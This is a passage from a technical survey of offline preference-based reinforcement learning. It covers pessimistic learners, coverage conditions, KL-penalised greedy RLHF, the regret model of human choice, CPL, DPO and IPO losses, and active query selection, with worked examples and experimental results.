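| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

Only the single comparison between actions 2 and 3 provides information about the first weight. Action 2 is worse than action 3 by 1 but still wins with probability 0.27. When it wins, the fitted first weight is almost certain to be positive, and the greedy learner picks action 1 or 2 and loses at least 1. More comparisons of actions 1 and 2 do not help. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss stays above 0.1 for every dataset size *N* above 500 comparisons.

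The pessimistic learner succeeds even though no comparison includes action 4. The advantage of action 4 over action 3 is the second weight, which is also the advantage of action 1 over action 2, and the data contain *N* − 1 comparisons of actions 1 and 2. The lower bound for action 4 therefore rises towards 0.1 as *N* grows, while the bounds for actions 1 and 2 stay low. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times for each size, the pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero and the greedy policy's did not.

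The example depends on one important direction having only a single comparison while all others have more. If the number of comparisons grows in every direction that matters, the whole ellipsoid shrinks and both learners find the best action. The theorem therefore shows that maximum likelihood can fail on some datasets, but not that it usually does.

The same paper covers datasets in which raters rank more than two options. OpenAI trained its language model InstructGPT on such rankings, using a loss that splits each ranking into all its pairs. Both this loss and the likelihood of the full ranking lead to good policies when combined with pessimism, but the full likelihood gives more precise estimates in large samples. In simulations, its advantage was larger with nine options per ranking than with four.

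Neural reward models are harder to handle because their features change during training. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that does not shrink with more data. They suggest approximations instead, such as existing pessimistic algorithms for offline reinforcement learning or a penalty for moving away from the original policy.

### From single choices to trajectories

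For trajectories, Zhu and colleagues sum the features of all steps and otherwise proceed as before, provided the environment's dynamics are known. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption of linear rewards. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, allows any class of reward functions, including functions that score a whole trajectory rather than each step.

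FREEHAND replaces the ellipsoid with a set $\mathcal R$ that contains every reward function whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the best fit. Writing $V^\pi_r$ for the expected return of policy π under reward *r*, and μ for the behaviour in the recordings, it chooses

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\big(V^\pi_r-V^\mu_r\big).$$

The recorded behaviour serves as the reference. The learner could always copy it and get a worst-case advantage of zero, so the policy it chooses is at least as good as the recorded behaviour whenever $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward.

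For one well-measured gap, ζ = 2 corresponds to about two standard errors. In the three-treatment example, a treatment that wins all four of its comparisons has no finite best estimate, but its lowest plausible gap at ζ = 2 is 0.43, higher than A's 0.28. Among 20 treatments no better than B, at least one gets such a record by luck 72% of the time, so ζ = 2 isn't cautious enough. At ζ = 4, the lowest plausible gap for that record falls to −0.54, while A's is still 0.22. In the theorem, ζ grows with the logarithm of the number $\mathcal N$ of meaningfully different reward functions. The dimension *d* has the same role in the radius of the ellipsoid.

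With probability at least 1 − δ, FREEHAND's loss relative to any target policy π is at most

$$c\;C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The coefficient $C_r$ measures coverage. For each candidate reward function, Zhan and colleagues divide its error in estimating how much the target policy improves on the reference by its typical error on the recorded pairs. $C_r$ is the largest such ratio. It is small if every reward function that fits the recorded comparisons also gives a roughly correct estimate of that improvement.

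Finding the best worst-case policy is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues propose replacing the strict limit on the likelihood with a penalty, then alternating between gradient steps that improve the policy and steps that make the reward function less favourable to it. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes ensuring enough conservatism as a primary challenge for offline preference learning. When the dynamics are also unknown, Zhan and colleagues take the worst case over plausible dynamics as well. Pace and colleagues are also pessimistic about a learned model of the environment.

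### Why trajectories are harder to cover than steps

In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the data include the reward of every step, the recordings only have to contain each step of a good policy often enough, and the steps can come from different recordings. Covering whole trajectories is much more demanding. If a good policy takes ten actions in a row, and each appears independently in half of the recordings, the coverage ratio for steps is 2. But only one recording in 1,024 contains the whole sequence, so the ratio for trajectories is 1,024.

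Zhan and colleagues prove that preference learning sometimes needs the stronger kind of coverage. Their example is essentially a robot that passes through two doorways and turns left or right at each. Half of the recorded trajectories go left then right, and the other half go right then left. In one possible world, each left turn earns 1 and each right turn earns 0. In another, the rewards are swapped. Every recorded trajectory has a return of 1 in both worlds, so every comparison is equally likely to go either way, and the learner cannot distinguish the worlds however many comparisons it sees. The best policy goes left twice in one world and right twice in the other, for a return of 2. Whatever policy the learner chooses, its expected return is at least 1 below the best in one of the two worlds.

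Each turn appears in half of the recordings, so the coverage ratio for steps is only 2. If the recordings included the reward of each step, a single recording would be enough to identify the true world. Without those rewards, the pessimistic learner can guarantee a return of 1 by copying the recordings, but it has no way to find the policy with a return of 2.

Trajectory coverage is a worst-case requirement that structure in the reward can relax. When rewards are linear in a few features, $C_r$ depends only on how well the comparisons vary those features, so it can be small even if no recording resembles the target policy, as with action 4.

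### When coverage of steps is enough

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a guarantee for preferences that needs coverage only of steps. This does not contradict the doorway example, because the guarantee assumes that all the recordings come from a single policy that chooses actions based only on the current state. In Zhan and colleagues' construction the state is the same at both choices, so such a policy could not make the second choice depend on the first. It would sometimes go left twice and sometimes right twice, and comparing those two trajectories reveals which world is real.

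The proof makes this precise with an inequality from earlier work. Let $g_h$ be the error in a candidate reward at step *h*, *H* the number of steps and *C* the coverage ratio for steps. Then

$$\Big(\mathbb E_\pi\sum_h g_h\Big)^2\;\le\;H\,C\;\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\Big(\sum_h g_h\Big)^2\Big].$$

The inequality requires that if the errors nearly cancel along the recorded trajectories, they also nearly cancel along those of the target policy. Let the error be the difference between the two worlds, which is +1 for each left turn and −1 for each right turn. For a policy that goes left twice, the left-hand side is 4. If the recorded turns are independent, the mean square over the recordings is 2 and the right-hand side is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the inequality holds. If they are coordinated, the errors cancel in every recording and the right-hand side is 0, so the inequality fails.

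Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC, alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. It evaluates the current policy by searching for a reward function and a value function (an estimate of the return still to come) that make the policy look as bad as possible compared with the recorded actions. It penalises pairs of functions that fit the preferences poorly, or in which the value of a step differs from its reward plus the value of what follows. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values and repeats. The final policy is chosen at random from all the policies produced in these rounds.

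The guarantee requires three further assumptions:

- The class of reward functions contains the true reward, which lies between 0 and 1 at every step.
- The class of value functions contains a good approximation of each policy's value.
- Taking any candidate value function and computing the value one step earlier, under any candidate reward, gives a function that the class can also approximate.

The third assumption, called completeness, is the most restrictive, because adding functions to the class can break it. If all three hold exactly and OPAC runs for at least *N* rounds, its loss is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order

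$$\sqrt{1+\frac1{\alpha}}\;\left(H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{b\,H\,C}{N}}\right),$$

where α and *b* are constants that depend on the logistic model and the range of returns. For fixed constants, doubling the length of an episode multiplies the number of comparisons needed by up to 16. The constants may hide a further cost, since the range of returns grows with the number of steps and near-certain answers teach little.

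Ren and Xie also prove lower bounds for a different kind of label, a noisy score for each trajectory whose average is the trajectory's return. With these labels, any learner needs on the order of *H*⁴/ε² trajectories to get within ε of the best policy, even if the dynamics are deterministic and the coverage ratio is at most 2. The known lower bound with a reward at every step is *H*³/ε², so having only one score per trajectory raises the bound by a factor of *H*. The proof does not cover preferences, so whether learning from them also requires on the order of *H*⁴/ε² trajectories remains open.

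The results also rely on a trajectory's return being the sum of its per-step rewards. Suppose instead that a trajectory succeeds only if every step succeeds, and the label records only the overall outcome. Ren and Xie show that the number of trajectories needed can then double with each added step. For 20 steps, bringing the expected loss below 1/8 can take more than 260,000 trajectories, even when the data cover every step well.

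### When greedy estimates suffice

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, argue that pessimism is often unnecessary. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference-based training of language models.) Their learner fits a reward by maximum likelihood and trusts it completely, but it pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. In language-model training, π₀ is typically the model before preference training. The learner maximises

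$$\mathbb E_\pi[r(s,a)]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far π is from π₀, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy has the form $\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta r(s,a)}$. Since Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps the probability of every action within a factor of $e^\eta$ of its probability under π₀.

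The penalty limits the damage from an estimate that is too high by chance. Suppose π₀ chooses treatments A, B and C as often as they appear in the comparisons, so it picks C 0.2% of the time. Suppose also that C's estimated lead over B is capped at 1 to respect the limit on rewards. At η = 1, the greedy learner picks A 60% of the time and C only 0.4% of the time. At η = 10, the penalty is too weak to help, and the learner picks C 60% of the time based on four comparisons.

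The penalty also reduces the loss from small errors in the estimated rewards. Without it, a tiny error can switch the policy completely from one action to another. The penalty makes the probabilities change smoothly, and near the optimum the loss is proportional to the square of the error. The number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best penalised value therefore grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Earlier pessimistic methods achieve the same rate, but the greedy learner has the advantage of avoiding their computationally demanding search for a worst case.

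Wu and colleagues' theorem is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' counterexample because only the theorem's objective penalizes leaving π₀. A designer who wants the highest return, with no such penalty, still faces the four-action problem. Zhu and colleagues themselves recommend a penalty of this kind as a practical form of pessimism.

The theorem also requires the recorded pairs to cover every action that π₀ might take, so it gives no guarantee if π₀ sometimes takes an action that nobody compared. The number of comparisons required includes the factor $6\eta e^{2\eta+1}$, which is about 120 at η = 1 and 1.8 million at η = 5. Wu and colleagues' main experiments, all at η = 1, test learning with new questions, so they don't test the offline result, which relies on the proof. In those experiments, the greedy learner did slightly worse than optimistic ones.

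Finally, the theorem covers only one-step decisions. If a trajectory's return can be as high as *H*, the same argument allows the policy to make a trajectory up to $e^{\eta H}$ times as likely as under π₀. For ten steps with *H* = 10 and η = 1, this factor is about 22,000.

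## Learning a policy without a reward model, and the regret model of human choice

The learners in the previous section all assume that raters tend to prefer the segment with the higher summed reward. Knox and colleagues tested that assumption with participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Each move cost one or two dollars depending on the road surface, a coin added a dollar and a roadblock took one away. Reaching the destination paid $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. Because they had taught the participants the rewards, they could calculate what any model of choice predicted for each pair.

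They compared the standard logistic model with a *regret model*, in which people prefer the segment whose actions fall less far short of the best available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return from state *s* onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the highest expected return after first taking action *a*. The regret of an action is $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$, the return that the action throws away, and the model is

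$$P(\tau^1\succ\tau^2)=\sigma\big(\mathrm{regret}(\tau^2)-\mathrm{regret}(\tau^1)\big),\qquad \mathrm{regret}(\tau)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

### One pair, two rankings

Without randomness, the sum simplifies to the value of the segment's first state, minus the reward the segment collects, minus the value of its last state. On the three-by-three grid, a robot that is *d* moves from the dock along the edge has a value of 10 − *d*. This gives the following regrets for three segments of two moves each.

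| Segment | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| From the start, two moves along the edge towards the dock | −2 | 0 |
| From the square below the dock, two moves away from it | −2 | 4 |
| From the square below the dock, one bump into the wall, then docking | 8 | 1 |

The summed-reward model scores the first two segments equally, although one robot is heading for the dock and the other is leaving it. It ranks the third segment far above the first and predicts that a rater with β = 1 almost always picks the third. The regret model reverses that ranking because the third robot wasted a move and collected the docking reward only because it started next to the dock. It predicts that the same rater picks the first segment over the third 73% of the time.

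If transitions are deterministic, the two models make the same predictions about whole trajectories that begin in the same state, because the first state has the same value for both trajectories and no reward remains to be collected at the end. Their predictions for routes A, B and C in the first section are therefore the same. The difference between the models matters for the short clips that robotics researchers usually show.

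### What people chose

Knox and colleagues scored each model by its cross-entropy loss on held-out answers. The regret model had a loss of 0.57 and the summed-reward model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% every time. The regret model predicted people's choices better, but neither model predicted them well. Their losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57% for the regret model and 54% for the summed-reward model on the answer people chose.

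Another test, which did not depend on the exact formulas, compared pairs of segments with the same difference in summed reward. People tended to prefer the segment that raised the van's expected future reward more. Summed reward alone cannot explain this, because it ignores where a segment starts and ends.

When answers were scarce, in batches of about 18 to 90, rewards that the researchers fitted under the regret model also produced near-optimal driving policies more often than rewards fitted under the summed-reward model. With 181 or more answers, both models always produced near-optimal policies. The setup favored the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second round of pairs specifically to help it. Without that round, the summed-reward model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

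This evidence comes from a single map with no randomness, and from people who had just learned the rewards in dollars. The regret model assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. The researchers made the best route difficult to see, so the experiment tested that assumption to some extent.

Knox and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to want raters who follow the regret model. With unlimited answers from such raters, we can identify the best policies, even if the raters never make a mistake. Adding a constant to the reward for every move can make wandering better than docking. These raters' answers would then change because docking early would be the wrong choice, whereas comparisons of summed reward between equally long segments would stay the same.

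Regret is hard to compute during learning because it depends on the optimal values for the candidate reward, which changes at every training step. Knox and colleagues approximated these values from a set of policies prepared in advance, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain that if people judge by regret, methods that assume summed reward learn the *optimal advantage function*, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, rather than a reward. This function is the negative of an action's regret. The summed-reward and regret models both put a sum over steps into the logistic function, so the same fitting procedure recovers the reward if raters add up rewards and the advantage if they judge by regret.

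The mistake is often harmless. In every state the best action has an advantage of 0 and worse actions have negative advantages, so an agent that treats the exact advantage as a reward still finds an optimal policy. It may even learn faster, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with a learned advantage function than with the true reward.

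A *learned* advantage can be wrong by an additive constant, because comparisons don't determine that constant. Suppose the small robot's function is too high by 1.5 at every step. A good move then earns 1.5, and bumping into a wall, whose true advantage is −1, earns 0.5. An agent that maximises the total does best by bumping into walls 16 times and docking on its last move. An agent that picks the action with the highest learned advantage in each state still drives straight to the dock, because the constant raises every action equally.

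The researchers compared these two ways of using the function in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, and performance differed in only 75 runs. They had predicted which way would do better based on whether the agent could earn a positive total by moving in a loop and whether the best policy ends the episode. The prediction was right in 73 of the 75. Extending segments past the end of an episode, with zero reward for the extra steps, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

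The regret model generated all the labels in these simulations. The results could therefore explain why summed-reward methods work well even if their model of people is wrong, but they don't add to the evidence that it is wrong.

### Changing how people answer

A designer can also keep the preference model and try to make raters' choices fit it better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this: showing people the calculated regret or summed reward of each segment, training them to apply one of the models, and changing only the wording of the question.

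Showing the numbers brought answers close to whichever model the researchers chose, but it is only a proof of concept because it requires knowing the reward in advance. Training worked about as well on the task people had practised. In a follow-up with a new task, however, training for one of the two models did not move answers towards it at all, possibly because the procedure was too tiring. Rewording the question shifted answers in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models and settings.

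These results make the earlier experiment's finding look less like a fixed fact about human judgement, since the better model depends partly on what raters are shown and asked. This matters even more when outcomes involve chance. If a robot takes the safest route but still slips into the puddle, a rater who judges the decision finds no fault, but one who judges the outcome does. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat outcome-based judgement as a third model, which coincides with regret only when outcomes don't depend on chance.

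### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way to use the regret model without calculating any optimal values. Their method, CPL, starts from a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied. It maximises

$$\mathbb E_\pi\sum_t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big),$$

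where α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy for this objective chooses each action with probability $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$ divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. The value of the state turns out to be $V^*(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, so the division amounts to subtracting $V^*$ in the exponent:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\alpha}=e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha},\qquad\text{hence}\qquad A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

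The advantage of an action is therefore just a scaled log-probability of the best policy. The regret model needs only advantages, so Hejna and colleagues replace each one with the log-probability under the policy that they are training. If $\tau^+$ is the preferred segment of a pair and $\tau^-$ the other, the loss is

$$L(\pi)=-\sum_{(\tau^+,\tau^-)}\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{\tau^+}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\alpha\sum_{\tau^-}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big).$$

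(Discounting multiplies each term by $\gamma^t$.) Minimising this loss is ordinary supervised learning and requires no reward model, value function or rollouts.

When α = 1, the formula reduces to the original Bradley–Terry form, and a segment's strength is the probability that the policy would take all of the segment's actions. If the policy gives the two actions in one segment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.8, that segment's strength is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it gives the two actions in another segment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, that segment's strength is 0.08. The predicted chance that a rater prefers the first segment is then 0.64/(0.64 + 0.08), or about 89%.

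The substitution also removes the additive constant that sent the small robot into the wall. A policy's probabilities must sum to one in every state, so the learner cannot raise all the log-probabilities together. Under this objective, every policy is optimal for at least one reward. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the policy that is optimal for the true reward, given unlimited answers from raters who follow the regret model. The regret in this proof includes the bonus for varied behaviour, so it differs slightly from the quantity in the van experiment.

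### Actions that nobody compared

With a finite dataset, more than one policy can minimize the loss. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, in which raters compare only the first two and split evenly. Policies with action probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both fit these answers perfectly, but the second mostly takes an action that no rater has judged.

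They correct this by multiplying the log-probabilities of the rejected segment by a number λ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the rater's λ in the first section). With α = 1, both policies have a loss of 0.69 per comparison under the original formula. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so training now favours actions that appear in the data.

This change to the loss is a cruder form of caution than the confidence sets of the previous section, because it discourages unfamiliar actions even when the comparisons provide information about them. In the four-action problem of Zhu and colleagues, the pessimistic learner correctly chose an action that no pair included, because the data still provided information about its features. The change to the loss also provides no guidance for states that don't appear in the recordings.

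### Results on robot tasks

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. They recorded segments from policies that succeeded about half the time and simulated the preference labels with the regret model. The main baseline, P-IQL, fitted a reward model and then ran a standard offline reinforcement learning algorithm. With 10,000 comparisons between 20,000 segments, and the positions of the arm and objects as input, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With only images as input, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally well on most tasks.

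CPL learned better from images when the researchers labelled every possible pair among 2,500 segments, or about three million pairs. With these labels, it beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on a fifth. A simulated rater can easily label that many pairs, but people could do so only by ranking the segments. CPL also took less time to train, at 10.2 hours for 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours for P-IQL's 9.6 million.

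The simulated labels match CPL's assumption, but P-IQL may also benefit from them because the advantage is an easy reward to learn from. A smaller test used human answers about two simulated robots, one that walks and one that hops, with 100 answers for each "expert" dataset and 500 for each "replay" dataset. The third method in the table, Preference Transformer, learns a reward model that can take earlier steps into account.

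| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL won clearly on one dataset and lost badly on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the Walker replay answers do not fit the regret model, because one person gave them all by following rules set in advance. Because there were so few answers, they also trained a separate model to predict which of two segments a person would prefer, and used its predictions as extra labels. That model serves part of the purpose of a reward model, although it scores whole segments instead of single steps.

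### The related derivation for language models

*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, uses the same substitution to train language models. A prompt *x* takes the place of the state, and a complete response *y* is a single action. The objective is the penalised one from the previous section, with reference policy $\pi_0$. With α for the weight of the penalty (1/η in that section), the best policy is

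$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\alpha\log Z(x).$$

The term with $Z(x)$ would be very hard to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But raters compare two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting the reward difference into the logistic model and replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives the DPO loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$:

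$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of their approach in which each segment has one step and both segments start in the same state. The advantage is then the reward minus a constant that the two responses share, so the regret and summed-reward models make identical predictions. DPO's success therefore doesn't show which model describes people better. The models' predictions differ when a conversation has several turns. Knox and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual practice of optimising each reply separately is hard to justify if the learned function is a reward, but correct if it is an advantage.

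### Squared loss against logistic loss

Small differences in raters' preferences can produce very large changes in a DPO policy. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and eight of ten raters prefer the first. The fitted reward gap is ln 4, and with α = 0.1 the loss is lowest when the policy makes the first response 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely as the second. If all ten raters prefer the first, the loss keeps falling as this ratio grows, so no finite ratio minimizes it. A method with a separate reward model can bound the reward so that the penalty for moving away from the reference policy keeps the learned policy close to it, but DPO has no separate reward to bound.

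*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses DPO and several relatives as one family. Let *z* be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, without the factor α. DPO minimises $\log(1+e^{-\alpha z})$, while IPO minimises $(z-c)^2$ for a fixed target *c*. If a fraction *p* of raters prefer the first response, the squared loss is lowest at *z* = *c*(2*p* − 1). Suppose *c* = 5 and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability. The first response then becomes about 20 times as likely as the second if eight out of ten raters prefer it, and about 150 times as likely if all of them do.

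Their theorem bounds how far the trained policy is from the one that minimises the expected loss on every pair. The bound is tighter when the data cover the responses that the ideal policy would give, and when the loss curves more steeply around its minimum. The squared loss has a second derivative of 2 everywhere, but the logistic loss flattens out at large *z*, for the same reason that near-certain answers provide little information, so a policy can be far from the ideal one while its loss is almost as low. In a small experiment on summarising text, the squared loss produced better policies than the logistic loss, as the theory suggests. Leaving out the reference policy made the results slightly but consistently worse.

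Each loss has its own ideal policy, so the theorem does not determine which loss to use. Suppose raters follow the logistic model with β = 1, response 1 is better than response 2 by 1, and response 2 is better than response 3 by 1. With *c* = 1, the squared loss has its minimum at *z* = 0.46 for each neighbouring pair and at 0.76 for responses 1 and 3. But the *z* of the outer pair has to be the sum of the other two, 0.92, so no policy can minimise the loss on all three pairs. The main theorem assumes that some policy can. Agarwal and colleagues prove another version for approximate fits, but a policy trained with the steeper loss still reproduces the raters' preferences somewhat inaccurately. Whether the stability is worth this distortion is an empirical question, and their experiment covers one task.

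### What a reward model is still good for

A policy is tied to the environment in which it was learned. If someone builds a wall across the top edge of the small robot's grid, a policy that learned to use that edge runs into the wall, while a learner with a reward model can plan a new route along the other edge without further human input. Knox and colleagues list this kind of transfer among the reasons for learning a reward. A reward model can also score unlabelled recordings, so a few hundred comparisons can guide learning from a much larger dataset. CPL's main loss uses only the labelled segments, so it depends more on what those segments cover.

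Researchers disagree about how much the reward model helps or harms. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DPR*, regard methods that train the policy directly as unstable and very sensitive to changes in the policy, and use a different kind of network to learn better rewards. Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, argue that reducing a complex preference to one number per step loses information, and that a policy may exploit errors in those numbers. Their method, OPPO, summarises each recorded trajectory as a vector *z* and trains a policy to reproduce the trajectory from its vector. It then uses the preferences to find the vector that best represents what raters want, and the policy acts according to that vector.

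### Learning the environment before the preferences

Yang and colleagues also search for a vector, but their method, FB-PbRL, first uses unlabelled recordings to estimate how often a policy will visit each state, giving later visits less weight. These visit counts can turn any reward into a value. Route C, for example, makes four moves, enters the puddle once and docks once. Multiplying these counts by their rewards of −1, −5 and 10 and adding the results gives the route's return of 1. A different reward would only require repeating this calculation.

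A network cannot store a count for every pair of states, so it learns two sets of features whose product approximates the counts. The forward features $F(s,a,z)$ describe where the agent will go if it takes action *a* and then follows the policy for the task represented by the vector *z*. The backward features $B(s)$ describe the states it might visit. The value of an action is approximately $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. The learner therefore has a policy for every *z* before any rater answers a question, and only needs to find the right one.

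FB-PbRL averages the backward features over each segment and searches for a *z* that points towards the preferred segments and away from the others. Yang and colleagues show that this amounts to fitting the standard logistic model with a reward of $B(s)^\top z$, provided that the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled. While the features stay fixed, the search is a convex problem with a few hundred unknowns, which is much easier than training a reward network. FB-PbRL therefore contains a simple reward, and it assumes that human choices depend on summed reward, not regret. A second stage adjusts the features and *z* together to make the representation more precise for the task.

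The main tests used recordings of agents exploring without a task, and 2,000 pairs with simulated labels. The scores below are averages over four tasks in each domain, and the maximum score is 1,000.

| Domain | Best earlier preference method | Search for *z* only | Search and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 253.8 | 533.4 | 762.9 |
| Quadruped | 631.1 | 663.4 | 846.9 |
| Point mass | 337.5 | 69.1 | 570.8 |

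On a fourth domain, Cheetah, the full method scored 621.7 and the best earlier method scored 313.4. The earlier methods included OPPO but not CPL, so the two main approaches in this section have not been compared directly. Reducing the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered FB-PbRL's score on the Quadruped tasks by only about 10%.

Most of this improvement seems to come from the representation rather than from avoiding a separate reward model. When Yang and colleagues added an ordinary logistic reward model to the same pre-trained features, the score was 536.6 on Cheetah and 600.6 on Walker, far above the earlier methods. On Quadruped, however, it was 714.1, so the direct search contributed more than half of the gain there.

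FB-PbRL had a smaller advantage with human labels. On two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, it scored 70.2 and 89.0, compared with 76.3 and 75.1 for an earlier method that also uses no reward model. On a button-pressing task, it succeeded 71.2% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the best earlier method.

Pre-training also can't make up for sparse recordings of some places. In one point-mass task, the agent has to reach the bottom-right corner of a maze, a corner the exploring agents seldom visited. FB-PbRL scored 6.2 on that task, compared with 926.6 when the goal was the top-left corner.

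## Choosing comparisons from recorded trajectories: OPRL

The learners in the previous two sections use whatever comparisons they receive. Often the recordings are still unlabelled, but a person is available to answer some questions about them. Shin and colleagues designed offline preference-based reward learning (OPRL) for this situation. OPRL picks pairs of segments from the recordings, asks a person which segment is better, and trains a policy without acting in the environment. The rater only watches recorded behaviour, so collecting answers puts no robot or patient at risk.

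### The algorithm

1. OPRL cuts the recordings into short segments and forms many random pairs. It asks about a few of them and fits reward models to the answers with the cross-entropy loss.
2. It scores the remaining pairs by how useful an answer would be.
3. It asks about the pair with the highest score, adds the answer to the data and refits the reward models. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the question budget runs out.
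4. It uses the learned reward to label every recorded step, including the many steps that no rater saw.
5. It runs an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the labelled recordings.

In the maze tasks, OPRL starts with five random pairs and then adds one pair per round. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a more complex state, it starts with 50 pairs and adds ten per round. In a test on HalfCheetah, choosing pairs actively helped most after 50 initial answers. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 answers are too few to produce useful uncertainty estimates, while 100 are enough to produce a good reward model without active selection.

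The score in step 2 is either disagreement or information gain, and both require several plausible reward models. OPRL can train an ensemble of seven networks with different random starting weights, or a single network with *dropout*. Dropout switches off random units in the last layer, so 30 passes over the same pair give 30 slightly different predictions.

For step 5, most of the experiments use advantage-weighted regression (AWR). This algorithm imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to high returns. It chooses the policy that maximises

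$$\sum_{(s,a)} e^{(G-V(s))/\nu}\,\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

where *G* is the return from that step to the end of the recording, *V*(*s*) is the average return from the same state, and ν controls how strongly the weights differ. With ν = 1, an action that led to 1 more than average gets about seven times the weight of an action that led to 1 less.

### Active questions against random ones

Shin and colleagues compared the query rules on five tasks. Scores in the table are scaled so that a policy that acts at random gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. Flow-Merge involves directing traffic at a motorway junction, and Kitchen involves operating household objects with a robot arm.

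| Query rule | Maze2D-Umaze | Maze2D-Medium | HalfCheetah-random | Flow-Merge | Kitchen-complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 78.2 | 71.6 | 96.1 | 110.1 | 79.6 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 93.5 | 86.4 | 113.7 | 89.0 | 105.0 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 89.2 | 71.0 | 100.6 | 92.1 | 158.8 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 88.0 | 52.6 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 48.5 |
| Dropout, information gain | 61.3 | 44.4 | 91.7 | 84.2 | 65.4 |

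Dropout did worse than random questions in nine of ten cases. Ensemble disagreement had the highest score on three of the five tasks and beat random questions on four. It did not beat them on Flow-Merge, although Shin and colleagues write in their discussion that it did so on all five.

Even the four wins are uncertain. Each score is an average of only three training runs, and the answers came from a simulated rater that always picked the higher true return. When Shin and colleagues used an average that gives less weight to the best and worst runs, the advantage of choosing questions by disagreement rather than at random shrank from 14.8 points to 0.8 on Maze2D-Medium and from 17.6 to 2.3 on HalfCheetah, though it grew on Kitchen.

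The ranking also depends on the offline algorithm. With conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data, ensemble disagreement scored 54.8 on Maze2D-Umaze and random questions scored 87.0. On Maze2D-Medium, information gain with an ensemble scored 115.4 and disagreement scored 33.1.

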